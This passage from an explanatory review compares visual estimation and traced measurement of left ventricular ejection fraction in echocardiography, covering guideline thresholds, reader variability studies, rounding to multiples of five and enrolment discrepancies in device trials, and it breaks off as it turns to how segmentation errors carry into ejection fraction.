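# Visual Estimation and Measurement in Echocardiography: How Experts and Machines Compare

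## What do a reader and a formula each do with a heart ultrasound?

Echocardiography is ultrasound imaging of the heart. A probe on the chest sends short pulses of sound into the body, the walls and valves of the heart reflect part of each pulse, and the machine builds a moving picture from the echoes. The examination, called an echocardiogram, uses no radiation, costs little compared with other heart scans and can be done at the bedside. Cardiologists use it to look at the valves, assess the size of the chambers and, most often, judge how well the left ventricle pumps blood through the aorta to the body.

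The usual measure of pumping is the ejection fraction (EF), the percentage of the blood in the left ventricle that the chamber pumps out in one beat. EF is the most widely used index of left ventricular function in patients with heart failure, a condition in which the heart cannot pump well enough for the body's needs. According to the review *Heart failure and left ventricular ejection fraction*, this is largely because ultrasound machines are widely available, scans are quick, and volumes are easy to measure.

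There are three ways to get an EF. A reader can estimate it by watching the moving images, without drawing or calculating anything. Cardiologists call this a visual estimate, or eyeballing. A reader can also trace the inner border of the ventricle on still frames and use a formula to calculate volumes from the outlines. Or a program can produce the EF, either by marking the ventricle in the images or by predicting it directly from the video. These methods often give different EFs for the same heart.

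### The views and the people who read them

The sonographer acquires the images by moving the probe through a set of standard positions. The position over the apex, the pointed lower end of the heart, matters most for EF because from there the beam runs the whole length of the ventricle. The apical four-chamber view shows a slice through both ventricles and both atria, the smaller chambers that fill them. Turning the probe on the same spot gives the apical two-chamber view, which shows only the left ventricle and left atrium.

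Each slice shows only two opposite walls of the ventricle. *Guidelines for the Standardization of Adult Echocardiography Reporting* (Taub, Stainback and colleagues, 2025) places the lower part of the septum (the partition between the ventricles) and the anterolateral wall in the four-chamber view, and the inferior and anterior walls in the two-chamber view. The remaining two, the inferolateral and anteroseptal walls, appear in an apical three-chamber view. The standard formula for EF does not use that view, but a reader estimating EF by eye will normally have watched it.

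In a hospital laboratory, the sonographer often makes the first measurements and enters them in a draft report. Taub and colleagues, writing for the American Society of Echocardiography, accept this but say that a sonographer should not give a diagnostic opinion and that only a physician qualified to interpret echocardiograms independently can issue the final report. The EF in a patient's record is therefore often a number that someone else or a machine entered first and a cardiologist then accepted or changed. Outside the laboratory, doctors in emergency rooms and intensive care also scan their own patients, usually with smaller machines, and act on what they see within minutes.

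### Ejection fraction and its thresholds

Two volumes define the EF. One is the volume at end-diastole, the moment when the ventricle is fullest, and the other is the volume at end-systole, when it is emptiest:

$$EF = \frac{V_{ED} - V_{ES}}{V_{ED}}$$

A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and 48 ml when empty pumps out 72 ml per beat, so its EF is 60%. A failing ventricle that has stretched to hold 200 ml and empties only to 128 ml also pumps out 72 ml, but its EF is 36%. EF measures how completely the ventricle empties rather than how much blood it pumps. It also varies with factors that have little to do with the muscle. The review *Left ventricular ejection fraction* (2024) lists the pressure and volume load on the heart, the shape of the cavity and the quality of the images.

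Morsing, Gnesin and colleagues (2026), in *What is a normal left ventricular ejection fraction in healthy adults?*, pooled ten population studies with 10,427 healthy adults and found a mean ejection fraction (EF) of 62.8%, with normal limits of about 52% and 73%. They estimated that only about one healthy person in a hundred has an EF below 50%. Women averaged nearly two percentage points higher than men. The studies' results differed far more than chance would explain, and sex, age and the choice between two- and three-dimensional ultrasound did not account for the differences, so the limits are less precise than they appear.

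Doctors base some treatment decisions on particular EF values. According to the summary of current recommendations in *ESC 2026* (Cardiac Rhythm News, 2026), certain patients with heart failure qualify for an implantable defibrillator, a device that stops a lethal heart rhythm with a shock, if their EF is 35% or less despite the best drug treatment. Cardiologists also consider a pacemaker that resynchronises the two sides of the ventricle at 35% or less. In the new European recommendations collected by Guideline Central (2026), ACE inhibitors (drugs that lower blood pressure and relieve the heart) are recommended for people with early, symptom-free heart disease and an EF of 40% or less, and beta-blockers, which slow the heart, for those in the same group with an EF below 50%. Doctors can consider semaglutide or tirzepatide for obese patients with symptoms and an EF of 45% or more.

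For years, cardiologists classified heart failure by EF as reduced (40% or less), mildly reduced (41% to 49%) or preserved (50% or more). The European Society of Cardiology's *2026 ESC Guidelines for the management of heart failure* (2026) dropped the middle group, so any EF below 50% now counts as reduced. Marianna Adamo, one of the task force's chairs, explained that the middle group came from the entry criteria of trials, and that its patients resemble those with lower values and probably respond to similar treatment.

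Two months earlier, by contrast, an international group had dropped rigid cut-offs. Its Second Universal Definition of Heart Failure (Walsh, Køber and colleagues, 2026) sorts patients into reduced, preserved and improved EF. The definition takes account of differences by sex, age and ethnicity, according to AlphaGalileo's *Global experts update heart failure definition to improve prevention, diagnosis and care* (2026), which carried the American Heart Association's announcement. Lars Køber helped lead both groups. The next American heart failure guideline, due in late 2027, will build on the new definition.

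Researchers have also tested whether to raise the EF cutoff for defibrillators. The CMR GUIDE trial randomised about 350 patients with an EF between 36% and 50% and scar in the heart muscle to a defibrillator or to an implanted monitor that only records the rhythm. According to the American College of Cardiology's *CMR GUIDE* (2026) summary, defibrillators did not significantly reduce sudden death and dangerous rhythms over a median of 6.3 years, although younger patients appeared to benefit. A defibrillator is therefore still standard for people with an EF of 35% but not for those with an EF of 36%.

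These thresholds are single numbers, but the lower limit of normal depends on the imaging method. In *Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction and Volumes*, Wood, Choy and colleagues (2013) gathered published limits for men and found 57% with one magnetic resonance technique, 55% with two-dimensional ultrasound, 49% in a study of three-dimensional ultrasound and 45% in one that used a radioactive tracer.

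### Tracing and the method of discs

Calculating an EF requires volumes, but ultrasound gives flat slices. The standard way to estimate volumes from these slices is the method of discs, also called Simpson's method, or biplane when it uses two views. It divides the ventricle into 20 thin discs of varying size, stacked from the valve to the apex, then calculates the volume of each and adds them up. *Recommendations for Cardiac Chamber Quantification by Echocardiography in Adults*, the joint American and European document by Lang, Badano and colleagues (2015), gives the detailed rules.

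The reader first steps through the four-chamber loop to find the frames where the cavity is largest and smallest, then does the same in the two-chamber loop. This gives four still images from two different heartbeats, because the sonographer records the views one after the other.

On each image, the reader traces the border between the blood and the wall. The line belongs at the edge of the compacted muscle, the solid part of the wall. Many ventricles have a spongy layer of muscular ridges inside that edge, which counts as cavity. Where the mitral valve separates the ventricle from the atrium, there is no wall to trace, so the reader closes the outline with a straight line across the valve ring. The length of the ventricle, L, runs from the middle of that line to the farthest point of the outline. If the two views give different lengths, Lang and colleagues recommend using the longer one.

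From here the software takes over. It divides L into 20 equal parts, and at each level it reads off one width from the four-chamber outline, *a*, and one from the two-chamber outline, *b*. The two slices cross roughly at right angles, so *a* and *b* serve as the two diameters of an ellipse, whose area is (π/4)·*a*·*b*. Multiplied by the thickness L/20, that is one disc. The whole ventricle is

$$V = \frac{\pi}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{20} a_i\, b_i\, \frac{L}{20}$$

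With all lengths in centimetres the answer comes out in millilitres.

The arithmetic is simpler for a cylinder, which doesn't taper like a real ventricle. A cylindrical ventricle that is 4.0 cm wide in both views and 9 cm long when full can be divided into 20 discs, each 0.45 cm thick. Each disc holds (π/4) × 4.0 × 4.0 × 0.45, or about 5.65 ml, for a total of 113 ml. When empty, the cylinder is 3.2 cm wide and 8 cm long, and each disc holds about 3.2 ml, for a total of 64 ml. The EF is (113 − 64)/113, or 43%. In Europe, a 43% EF in a heart failure patient has counted as reduced since August 2026 and counted as mildly reduced before then. Recommendations with an upper limit of 40% don't cover this patient.

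The disc formula assumes little about the ventricle's overall shape, since the discs are wider wherever the ventricle bulges. Older formulas used a single width and assumed the ventricle was a regular ellipsoid, and Lang and colleagues no longer recommend them for clinical use. The disc formula misses anything outside its two slices. A scar that deforms only the inferolateral wall, for example, changes neither outline, so it doesn't affect the calculated volume. If the image plane misses the tip of the ventricle, an error called foreshortening, the chamber looks too short and the calculated volume is too small.

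Heartbeats vary, so one beat is a weak basis for a measurement. Lang and colleagues suggest averaging three beats in a patient with a regular rhythm and at least five in atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm in which the ventricle fills differently each time. Each beat needs two outlines in each of two views, so three beats require 12 tracings and five require 20. The committee conceded that this takes a lot of time and accepted representative beats for everyday work.

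### Looking

To make a visual estimate, the reader watches the same loops several times and in several views, then gives a number without tracing outlines. Most of the information comes from three features of the heart's motion.

The most direct feature is the size of the cavity, the dark area inside the walls, and how much it shrinks with each beat. The second is how much the walls thicken, because heart muscle thickens as it contracts. A wall that moves inward without thickening may just be pulled along by the muscle next to it. Echocardiographers grade thickening segment by segment. In the scoring scheme that Taub and colleagues give, a segment that thickens by more than 50% is normal, one that thickens by less than 10% is akinetic, meaning it is effectively not contracting, and those in between are hypokinetic. The last feature is the motion of the valve plane. The apex stays nearly still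 while the ring of the mitral valve moves toward it, so the ventricle shortens as well as narrows.

In *Left Ventricular Apical Long-Axis Length and Ejection Fraction*, Sawalha, Rana and colleagues (2025) tested how well the ventricle's shortening alone separates normal hearts from those with a reduced EF. Using 260 echocardiograms from the University of Arkansas, they measured only the ventricle's length in the four-chamber view, full and empty. On average, it fell from 8.3 to 6.4 cm in hearts with a normal EF and from 9.0 to 8.3 cm in hearts with a reduced EF. A shortening of more than 1.4 cm correctly identified 94% of the normal hearts and wrongly included about 4% of the others. That is a striking result for such a simple measurement, but the test was easy. The average EF was 62% in the normal group and 27% in the reduced group, few hearts were near the border, and the study included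 only echocardiograms with good images. The biplane formula used for comparison also includes length.

No rule fixes how a reader weighs these impressions against one another. The reader also has to judge a change in volume from a change in area, a conversion the formula does automatically. In the worked example, the cylinder narrows by a fifth and shortens by a ninth. Its area on the screen shrinks by 29%, but the EF is 43% because the volume shrinks in three dimensions and the picture shows only two. A reader who reported the share of the dark area that vanished would be 14 points too low. Experienced readers do not make that mistake, since they have learned from many cases with known values what a heart with an EF of 43% looks like. But they get the number by matching the image to memory, so nobody can check it step by step, whereas a tracing leaves a line on the image that a colleague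 can dispute.

A visual reader, however, can use information that the formula leaves out, including the three-chamber view and the short-axis slices across the ventricle. The reader can also discount a wall that a rib hides for half the beat and form one judgement from ten heartbeats.

Visual estimation persists mostly for practical reasons. It takes seconds, and many handheld machines have no biplane tool. Patients who need an urgent answer are often hard to image. Sawalha and colleagues mention obesity, lung disease, chest tubes, bandages and breast implants, any of which can hide the border that a tracing has to follow. They also observe that the extremes are easy to judge, since nobody confuses a small, vigorous ventricle with a large one that barely moves. It is harder to distinguish low normal from mildly reduced function, and the 50% cutoff lies between them.

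### What the guidelines ask for

In their 2015 recommendations for the professional societies, Lang and colleagues favour biplane disc summation for calculating volumes from two-dimensional images. If two or more neighbouring segments of the wall are hard to see, they recommend injecting a contrast agent, tiny gas bubbles that make the blood brighter in the image and sharpen its edge. They also note that three-dimensional ultrasound needs no assumption about shape and avoids foreshortening, although it depends on good images. The 2015 document is still the reference, and the German cardiology portal Herzmedizin has described a joint European and American successor as upcoming.

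The rules for reporting are looser. Taub and colleagues ask for the EF and the method used to obtain it, and they accept visual assessment, linear measurement, volumetric measurement "or a combination". They sensibly want whole numbers, because precision in a report should be appropriate to the measurement, and they allow a range. They also want only one value per report, and their example of what to avoid is a report that gives 35% by eye, 42% from a three-dimensional scan and 28% by biplane tracing for the same patient.

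The advice makes sense for the family doctor who has to act on the report, but it also hides disagreement between methods from everyone outside the laboratory. When a physician settles on "35%" after a tracing gave 28%, the final number is partly a measurement and partly an opinion about the measurement, and only the word "combination" indicates this. Some examinations rely almost entirely on visual judgement. When the probe is in the patient's oesophagus, Taub and colleagues require a qualitative judgement of the ventricle and leave the numbers optional. In a stress test, they ask the reader to state at each stage whether the EF rose, fell or stayed the same.

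### The vocabulary of disagreement

A small invented example illustrates most of the statistical terms needed to compare these methods. Five patients have cardiac MRI (magnetic resonance imaging of the heart), which Wood and colleagues describe as the reference method for ventricular volumes and EF. MRI is the reference standard here, meaning that the comparison treats its measurements as true. A cardiologist who has not seen the MRI results then visually estimates each patient's EF from the ultrasound loops.

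| Patient | Cardiac MRI | Visual estimate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 29% | −1 |
| B | 38% | 43% | +5 |
| C | 47% | 46% | −1 |
| D | 55% | 60% | +5 |
| E | 62% | 64% | +2 |

The bias is the average of the signed differences, (−1 + 5 − 1 + 5 + 2)/5 = +2 points, so this cardiologist reads a little high on average. The mean absolute error is the average size of the differences, ignoring their signs, (1 + 5 + 1 + 5 + 2)/5 = 2.8 points. A low bias alone doesn't show that a reader is accurate, because a reader with equal numbers of +10 and −10 errors would have zero bias and a mean absolute error of 10 points.

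The limits of agreement are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, a range that holds about 95% of the differences. Here the standard deviation is 3 points, so the limits run from about −4 to +8. Wood and colleagues describe a method with a bias of −5 and two standard deviations of 10, which gives limits of −15 and +5. For a patient whose true EF is 40%, any reading from 25% to 45% would be within that method's limits. A laboratory that knows its readers are 2 points high can subtract 2, but it can't correct scatter this way. Patient B's EF was 38% on MRI and 43% by eye, and subtracting the bias still leaves the visual estimate at 41%, above the 40% line.

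Spread is the standard deviation of several readings of the same case. If five cardiologists watch patient C's loops and answer 44, 44, 47, 50 and 50, the spread is 3 points. Spread is easy to confuse with limits of agreement, which are always larger. When two independent readings each have a spread of 3, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, about 4.2, and the limits of agreement are roughly plus and minus 8, so one author can write "3 points" and another "8 points" about equally good readers.

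Within-reader variability is how much one person's readings of the same images differ, for example 46% on Monday and 49% a month later. Between-reader variability is how much different people's readings of the same images differ. Test-retest variability is how much readings differ between two separate scans of the same patient. It includes the other two kinds, plus the effects of changes in the scan or the patient, such as a probe placed a centimetre lower, a different breath hold, or a change in blood pressure. Studies in which readers reread the same stored loops leave out these effects, so they report less variability than a patient would meet at a follow-up visit. None of the three involves a reference standard, so a cardiologist who always reads exactly 7 points too high has no within-reader variability.

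Some papers give variability as a percentage of the measurement, so "10%" at an EF of 40% means 4 percentage points, while others use "10%" to mean 10 percentage points, which can mislead a newcomer. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which many papers report, can also mislead. It approaches 1 when patients differ from one another much more than repeated readings of one patient do, so the same readers making errors of the same size will get a higher coefficient in a sample with EFs from 15% to 70% than in one with EFs from 40% to 55%.

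## How well does an expert's visual estimate repeat itself?

Within-reader variability is hard to measure because a cardiologist who knows that a clip will be repeated may try to remember the first answer. Cole, Dhutia and colleagues (2015) hid the repeats to avoid this problem in *Defining the real-world reproducibility of visual grading of left ventricular function*. They duplicated 20 clips from patients who had come for routine echocardiograms, shuffled the 40 clips and presented them as 40 different patients. Every clip showed only the four-chamber view. Two of the researchers had checked that the set included good and bad images as well as strong and weak hearts, and the average estimates ranged from 24% to 68%.

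Thirty-five readers from three institutions assessed the set of clips. All used echocardiography regularly, their median experience was four years, and 19 held formal accreditation. For each clip they graded the ventricle as hyperdynamic (unusually vigorous), normal, or mildly, moderately or severely impaired. They also estimated the EF by eye and rated the image quality from 0 to 100. They had no time limit but generally needed less than a minute per clip. Both viewings used the same recording, so any difference between a reader's two answers came from the reader.

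### Same clip, second answer

The readers gave the same grade both times in 68% of 637 pairs of readings. Their two grades differed by one grade in 24% of pairs, by two in 6%, and by three grades, the difference between normal and severely impaired, in five pairs (1%).

Shifts between normal and abnormal matter most, because a doctor who sees a normal heart on a bedside scan may not order a full examination. When Cole and colleagues merged the five grades into normal and abnormal, readers agreed with their own earlier verdicts 82% of the time, with only minutes between viewings.

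Different readers agreed less. Pairs of readers gave the same grade about half the time, and they agreed on whether the heart was normal or abnormal 70% of the time on the first viewing and 73% on the second. All the readers gave the same grade in only one of the 40 viewings, and they disagreed when they saw that clip again. In seven viewings the group used all five grades, so at least one reader called the heart hyperdynamic while another called it severely impaired.

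The EF estimates varied in a similar way. The difference between a reader's two estimates of the same clip had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. The spread of different readers' estimates of the same clip averaged 8.3 points.

Cardiologists usually find very weak and very strong hearts easy to judge, as Sawalha and colleagues also remarked. The grades seemed to support this, with most of the disagreement in the middle of the scale, but the EF estimates varied as much at the extremes as elsewhere. Cole and colleagues suspect that the grading scale creates the apparent agreement. Two readers who disagree about how badly a very weak ventricle is impaired must still both grade it "severely impaired", whereas they can give different percentages.

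### Two sources of error

The two standard deviations, 7.6 and 8.3, are enough to work out how much of the scatter comes from readers disagreeing with themselves and how much from readers disagreeing with one another. Any single estimate *x* of a clip can be written as

$$x = m + b + e$$

where *m* is the average that all readers would give that clip, *b* is the amount by which this reader consistently departs from the average, and *e* is whatever changes from one viewing to the next.

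When one reader estimates the same clip twice, *m* and *b* are the same both times and cancel out of the difference, which leaves only the two values of *e*. Their difference is √2 times as large as either, so the viewing-to-viewing error is 7.6/√2, or about 5.4 points. The spread across readers contains both *b* and *e*, and independent errors add as squares, so the standard deviation of *b* is

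$$\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.4^2} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

Self-disagreement thus accounts for about 42% of the variance. If a hospital sent every scan to one cardiologist, the spread would fall only from 8.3 points to 5.4. That cardiologist's departures from the average would remain but go unseen. Some would come from consistently reading hearts high or low, which a laboratory could detect by comparing its readers' averages. Others would be specific to one heart, for instance if the cardiologist always discounts a blurred side wall that colleagues count. The published summary figures do not separate the two.

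If the same reader makes both estimates, a change at follow-up has to exceed about 15 points in either direction (1.96 × 7.6) to fall outside the 95% range expected from re-reading alone. If a different reader makes the second estimate, the threshold is about 23 points (1.96 × √2 × 8.3).

Clinical definitions require a smaller change than that. The 2021 Universal Definition of heart failure counts a patient's EF as improved if it starts below 40%, rises by at least 10 points and ends above 40%, according to *Left ventricular ejection fraction digit bias and reclassification of heart failure* (Savarese, Gatti and colleagues, 2024). If the errors follow a bell curve, a second estimate of an unchanged heart will be at least 10 points higher about one time in eleven with the same reader and about one time in five with a different one. A rise this large is more likely for patients whose first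 estimate was too low, and a group that doctors select for low estimates includes many such patients.

A real follow-up visit adds test-retest variability, which Cole and colleagues deliberately left out. If a new probe position and a different day added an illustrative 4 points of error to each scan, the same reader's estimate would have to change by about 19 points instead of 15 to exceed the expected variability. Cole and colleagues advise referring doctors not to assume that even a large change in visual EF reflects a real change in the patient. A change in EF is more believable when the patient also has new symptoms.

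### Can readers tell when they are wrong?

Poor images explain some of the scatter. Cole and colleagues averaged everyone's quality ratings for each clip and found that clips with better ratings had a smaller spread of EF estimates (a correlation of −0.62). But even for the best images, the spread between readers was at least 5 points.

In the clinic, readers have only their own rating of image quality, which was almost useless for judging whether colleagues would give the same EF. An estimate from an image the reader considered perfect was likely to be only about 2.5 points closer to the group's average than one from the worst image imaginable. Part of the reason is that readers rated quality inconsistently. The difference between a reader's two ratings of the same clip had a standard deviation of 17.8 on the 100-point scale. Cole and colleagues looked for a quality score above which readers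 could trust their own estimates and found none.

Years of experience had almost no correlation (0.02) with how far a reader's estimates fell from the group's average. Accredited readers came slightly closer to that average than the others, by 1.55 points, and their repeat estimates were a little more consistent. Cole and colleagues give limits of agreement between first and second estimates of −13.8 to +13.1 points for accredited readers and about ±16.5 points for the rest.

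Cole and colleagues conclude that the reproducibility of visual estimation has a limit that skill cannot raise much. Their evidence for this is weaker than for their main results. Half the readers had between two and six years of experience, so the study had few veterans who might have shown a benefit from long practice. Distance from the group's average also measures conformity, so a reader who is right when most of the group is wrong scores badly.

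### Why other studies report smaller errors

In *Visually estimated ejection fraction by two dimensional and triplane echocardiography*, Shahgaldi, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2009) report a within-reader variability of 3.8% and a between-reader variability of 7.5% for visual estimates from ordinary two-dimensional images. The 7.5% is not directly comparable to the 7.6 points of Cole and colleagues, because the two figures use different units and measure different things.

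Shahgaldi and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the difference between two readings by √2 and expressed the result as a percentage of the average EF, which was 55%. Their 3.8% for the same reader is therefore 0.038 × 55, or about 2.1 points, compared with 5.4 points for a single reading in the larger study. Their 7.5% between readers is about 4.1 points, compared with 8.3. By these figures, their readers were about two and a half times as consistent with themselves and twice as consistent with each other as those in the larger study. The 4.1 is slightly too low, because a standard deviation of differences ignores any constant gap between two readers.

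Several features of the 2009 study would make its variability figures small. It had only two readers, both experienced and from the same research group, which is too few to show how widely readers across the profession differ. The 30 patients had an average age of 39, and most had a normal EF. Young patients tend to give clear images, and a reader who puts most normal hearts at 55% or 60% will easily repeat those answers. The readers made their second estimates a week after the first, without access to the earlier ones, but they were working through a known set of 30 patients, whereas Cole's readers did not know that any clip was a repeat. Shahgaldi and colleagues expected more variability in everyday practice and advised laboratories that rely on visual estimates to test their readers regularly.

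The larger study's figure of 8.3 points, by contrast, may well overstate the spread among cardiologists who watch a full examination, because Cole and colleagues showed readers only one view. They argued that extra views would only have increased disagreement, since each reader might have weighed the views differently. That is possible, but a second view also adds information, and a reader who is unsure of a blurred wall in one view may be able to judge it from the other. Shahgaldi's readers had the four-chamber and two-chamber views side by side.

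Small studies of measured EFs also report small errors. In *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice* (2026), two observers differed by 1.1 points on average, and the error of a single measurement was 2.3 points. The table shows all three studies on the same scale.

| Study | Method and readers | Error of one reading, same reader | Spread across readers | Change needed, same reader | Change needed, different readers |
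|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and colleagues | By eye, 35 readers | 5.4 points | 8.3 points | 15 points | 23 points |
| Shahgaldi and colleagues | By eye, 2 readers | 2.1 points | 4.1 points | 6 points | 11 points |
| *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice* | Measured, 2 observers | not given here | 2.3 points | not given here | 6.4 points |

In *Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function*, Roberts, Sanyaolu and colleagues (2025) pooled intraclass correlations for EFs that clinicians measured manually, and got 0.88 for the same clinician (five studies) and 0.83 for different clinicians (three studies). If all the estimates in Cole's study together had a standard deviation of 13.5 points, as the paper appears to mean, the equivalent values for visual estimates are about 0.84 and 0.62. This rough comparison suggests that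 measuring hardly makes a reader more consistent but noticeably improves agreement between readers. It is weak evidence, because the patients in the pooled studies may have varied more or less than Cole's.

Recent studies of visual estimation mostly use grades and report a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). In *Comparison of visual estimation of ventricular systolic function with quantitative echocardiographic markers* (2026), a study of newborns, one rater's repeated grades of the left ventricle matched 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced a match about 59% of the time. Visual estimates seemed useful for spotting severe dysfunction, but operators agreed less about mild and moderate cases.

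Bedside studies of adults report better agreement, at least on simple questions. In *Focused cardiac ultrasound conducted by neurologists in patients with stroke* (2026), neurologists and cardiologists judging left ventricular dysfunction reached a kappa of 0.60. Kappa was 0.64 among patients whose hearts the neurologists could see clearly, a difference well within the margin of error. In *Demonstrating Feasibility of Point of Care Ultrasound (POCUS)-Guided Inpatient Transthoracic Echo Triage* (2025), where 93% of the scans were at least fair in quality, hospital doctors and cardiologists reached 0.84 on a two-way classification. If Cole's readers had split their verdicts evenly between normal and abnormal, their agreement of 70% to 73% would correspond to a kappa of 0.40 to 0.46. None of the bedside figures measures how often a doctor would repeat their own verdict.

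### Rounding to fives

Readers who estimate by eye tend to choose round numbers. Those in Cole's study favoured multiples of five, and the researchers allowed this because it is normal practice.

Rounding contributes little to the overall scatter. Rounding to the nearest five adds an error with a standard deviation of 5/√12, or about 1.4 points, which is small next to 5.4 because errors add as squares. But rounding matters at the thresholds, many of which are multiples of five. Suppose the visual estimates for the patient in the earlier worked example, whose EF was 43%, also average 43%, with a spread of 8.3 points. If readers report whole numbers, about 38% of them will put this patient at 40% or below. If they round to the nearest five, everyone whose impression is below 42.5% will do so, and the share rises to about 48%.

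Savarese and colleagues estimated that about 37% of the EFs recorded in a registry of 25,154 heart failure patients had been rounded to a number ending in 0 or 5. The patients were enrolled between 2011 and 2018 at 337 centres in Europe and surrounding regions, and the estimate came from comparing their recorded EFs with a smooth curve. An EF of exactly 40% appeared about a third more often than the curve predicted, and 7% of the patients with a recorded EF had that value. In 2021 the European guidelines moved an EF of 40% from "mildly reduced" to "reduced", which reclassified about a third of the mildly reduced group. Under the 2026 guidelines, rounding 48% up to 50% takes the patient out of the reduced category.

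Patients with round EFs also had an 11% higher risk of death and of hospital admission for heart failure, but they were older and sicker to begin with, and Savarese and colleagues did not adjust the comparison for differences between the groups. They wonder whether rounding goes with less rigorous care, since these patients' records also had more gaps.

An ejection fraction reported as a round number may have been measured rather than estimated by eye. In the German study *Improvement of left ventricular ejection fraction in revascularized postmyocardial patients* (2017), doctors averaged three biplane tracings per patient and then rounded the result to a multiple of five.

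### Visual estimates in device trials

Large trials have also used visual estimates to select patients. MADIT-CRT tested whether a defibrillator that also resynchronises the heart works better than a plain defibrillator in patients with mild heart failure. Its 110 hospitals determined each patient's EF themselves and could enrol those with an EF of 30% or less. A central laboratory in Boston later traced the ventricles in the baseline scans and calculated the EF by the method of discs, so nearly every patient had two EFs.

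Kutyifa, Kloppe and colleagues (2013), in *The Influence of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction*, compared hospitals' ejection fractions with a central laboratory's for 1,809 patients. Multiples of five made up 72% of the hospitals' values, against the 20% expected if readers had no preference. The laboratory's tracings put 696 patients (38%) above the trial's 30% limit for enrollment. The hospitals' values explained only about a tenth of the variation in the laboratory's.

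Kutyifa and colleagues suggest that the hospitals may have read low because their doctors knew the patient's condition and may have leaned toward a number that allowed enrolment. Neutral readers would also have produced some of the mismatch. Of two patients with a true EF of 32%, a doctor might estimate 30% for one and 35% for the other, and only the one with the low estimate would be enrolled. The study design also partly explains the weak correlation, because all the patients came from a narrow range of EFs, which lowers a correlation.

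Most of the misses were small. Half of the 696 patients had a traced EF of 31.8% or less, and three quarters had one of about 33% or less. The laboratory's own tracings had a coefficient of variation of 5.5%, which is about 1.7 points at an EF of 30%, so some of these patients could have met the limit on a second tracing. Readers with an error of 8 points would probably have let in patients with a much wider range of EFs. The trial doctors may have done better because they had full examinations or earlier results.

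Other trials had the same problem. In PROSPECT, another trial of resynchronisation, the central laboratory put 86 of 361 patients (24%) above an EF of 35%. REVERSE tested resynchronisation in mild heart failure with an EF limit of 40%, and Cole and colleagues report that the hospitals' values in that trial also looked like visual estimates. Linde, Daubert and colleagues (2013) report in *Impact of Ejection Fraction on the Clinical Response to Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy* that a central laboratory in REVERSE, whose readers did not know the patients' treatment, placed 177 patients above 30% and 431 at or below it.

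In both MADIT-CRT and REVERSE, patients with an ejection fraction above 30% seemed to benefit about as much as those below, so the loose entry readings did not undermine the results. They also gave researchers data on patients whom a strict reading would have excluded. Cole and colleagues consider a quick, cheap estimate a reasonable way to recruit when the treatment should work across a broad group, as long as everyone expects that a central laboratory may later disagree. When a patient's treatment depends on whether the ejection fraction is 35% or 36%, there is usually no central laboratory to check the estimate.

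## Why do careful tracings of the same heart disagree?

Tracings ought to vary less than visual estimates, because the reader only draws a line and software does the arithmetic. In *A graphical analysis of aspects contributing to the spreading of measurements*, Knackstedt, Schummers and colleagues (2023) tested how much that line varies by giving images of the same 15 hearts to 42 doctors in the Netherlands and Germany. All had worked in an echocardiography laboratory, and 18 were still training as cardiologists. Each traced the ventricle at its fullest and emptiest in the four-chamber and two-chamber views.

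The study removed several common causes of disagreement. The doctors all worked from the same recordings, and the software fixed the frames, so they traced the heart at the same instant. The software also hid the calculated EF, so nobody could adjust an outline to make the EF match their impression of the heart. Almost all the remaining disagreement came from where each doctor drew the outline.

### Where the outlines differ

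The researchers placed 99 evenly spaced points on every outline, overlaid the outlines of each image, and computed a reference contour from where they were densest. The median distance between a doctor's line and this contour was 3.6 mm, which at one wall alone is 9% of the width of a 4 cm cavity. The reference contour is only a consensus, and the study had no MRI to check it against, so a doctor far from the group may have been right.

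The distance depended on the part of the heart. The table gives medians in millimetres.

| Part of the outline | Full ventricle | Empty ventricle |
|---|---|---|
| Septal wall (four-chamber view) | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Inferior wall (two-chamber view) | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Lateral wall (four-chamber view) | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Anterior wall (two-chamber view) | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Near the apex, four-chamber view | 3.9 | 3.8 |
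| Near the apex, two-chamber view | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Overall, the doctors disagreed only 0.2 mm more in the two-chamber view than in the four-chamber view. The apex was a larger source of disagreement. Between 65% and 72% of their apex positions fell inside a circle of 1 cm² (a radius of 5.6 mm) around the group's position, compared with about 86% for the mitral ring at the septum and the inferior wall. The apex sets the length of the ventricle, and that length sets the thickness of all 20 discs, so misplacing the apex changes the calculated volume.

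Knackstedt and colleagues note that the angle of the ultrasound beam cannot explain why the lateral wall is harder to trace than the septum, since both walls lie at the same angle to the beam in a standard view. *Systematic Comparison of Left Ventricular Geometry Between 3D-Echocardiography and Cardiac Magnetic Resonance* suggests other causes. It compared the two methods in 70 people and found that the ultrasound and MRI surfaces lay 11 to 15 mm apart at the base of the anterolateral wall but 6 mm apart in the middle of the septum. The larger gaps coincided with lost signal in the anterior regions and visible muscular ridges along the lateral wall.

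The ridges are hard to trace even in a clear image, because they count as part of the cavity but look like wall. *Valid and Reproducible Quantitative Assessment of Cardiac Volumes by Echocardiography* advises readers to look for the gaps between the ridges and draw the line where the gaps end. It also warns against closing the outline at the mitral leaflets, because they normally do not lie at the level of the valve ring.

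Small shifts in the traced line can change the measured volume substantially. In *Real-Time 3D Echocardiographic Quantification of Left Ventricular Volumes*, Mor-Avi, Jenkins and colleagues scanned an egg-shaped test object and measured its volume as 68.7 ml. When they moved the traced surface outward by 1 mm, a difference barely visible on the screen, the measured volume rose by 7.4 ml, or 11%. The same shift adds proportionally less to a larger chamber. It would add about 14% to a 48 ml sphere and 8.5% to a 200 ml sphere.

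Doctors also had consistent habits. Knackstedt and colleagues sorted them by whether their outlines ran inside the reference contour, along it or outside it, before looking at the EFs. The median EF was 46% among the 13 doctors who traced inside the contour, 49% among the 21 who traced along it and 53.5% among the 8 who traced outside it. The same heart could thus have an EF 7.5 points higher when traced by a doctor who draws wide rather than tight. Experience made little difference. The median EF was 49% among doctors with less than five years of echocardiography, and 48% among those with five to ten years and those with more.

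### From a volume error to an EF error

EF depends on the ratio of two volumes, so an error in one can add to an error in the other or offset it. Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The segmentation ceiling*, worked out the relation in order to judge computer programs, but the algebra applies equally to a person's outlines. It starts from the definition of EF in a slightly different form:

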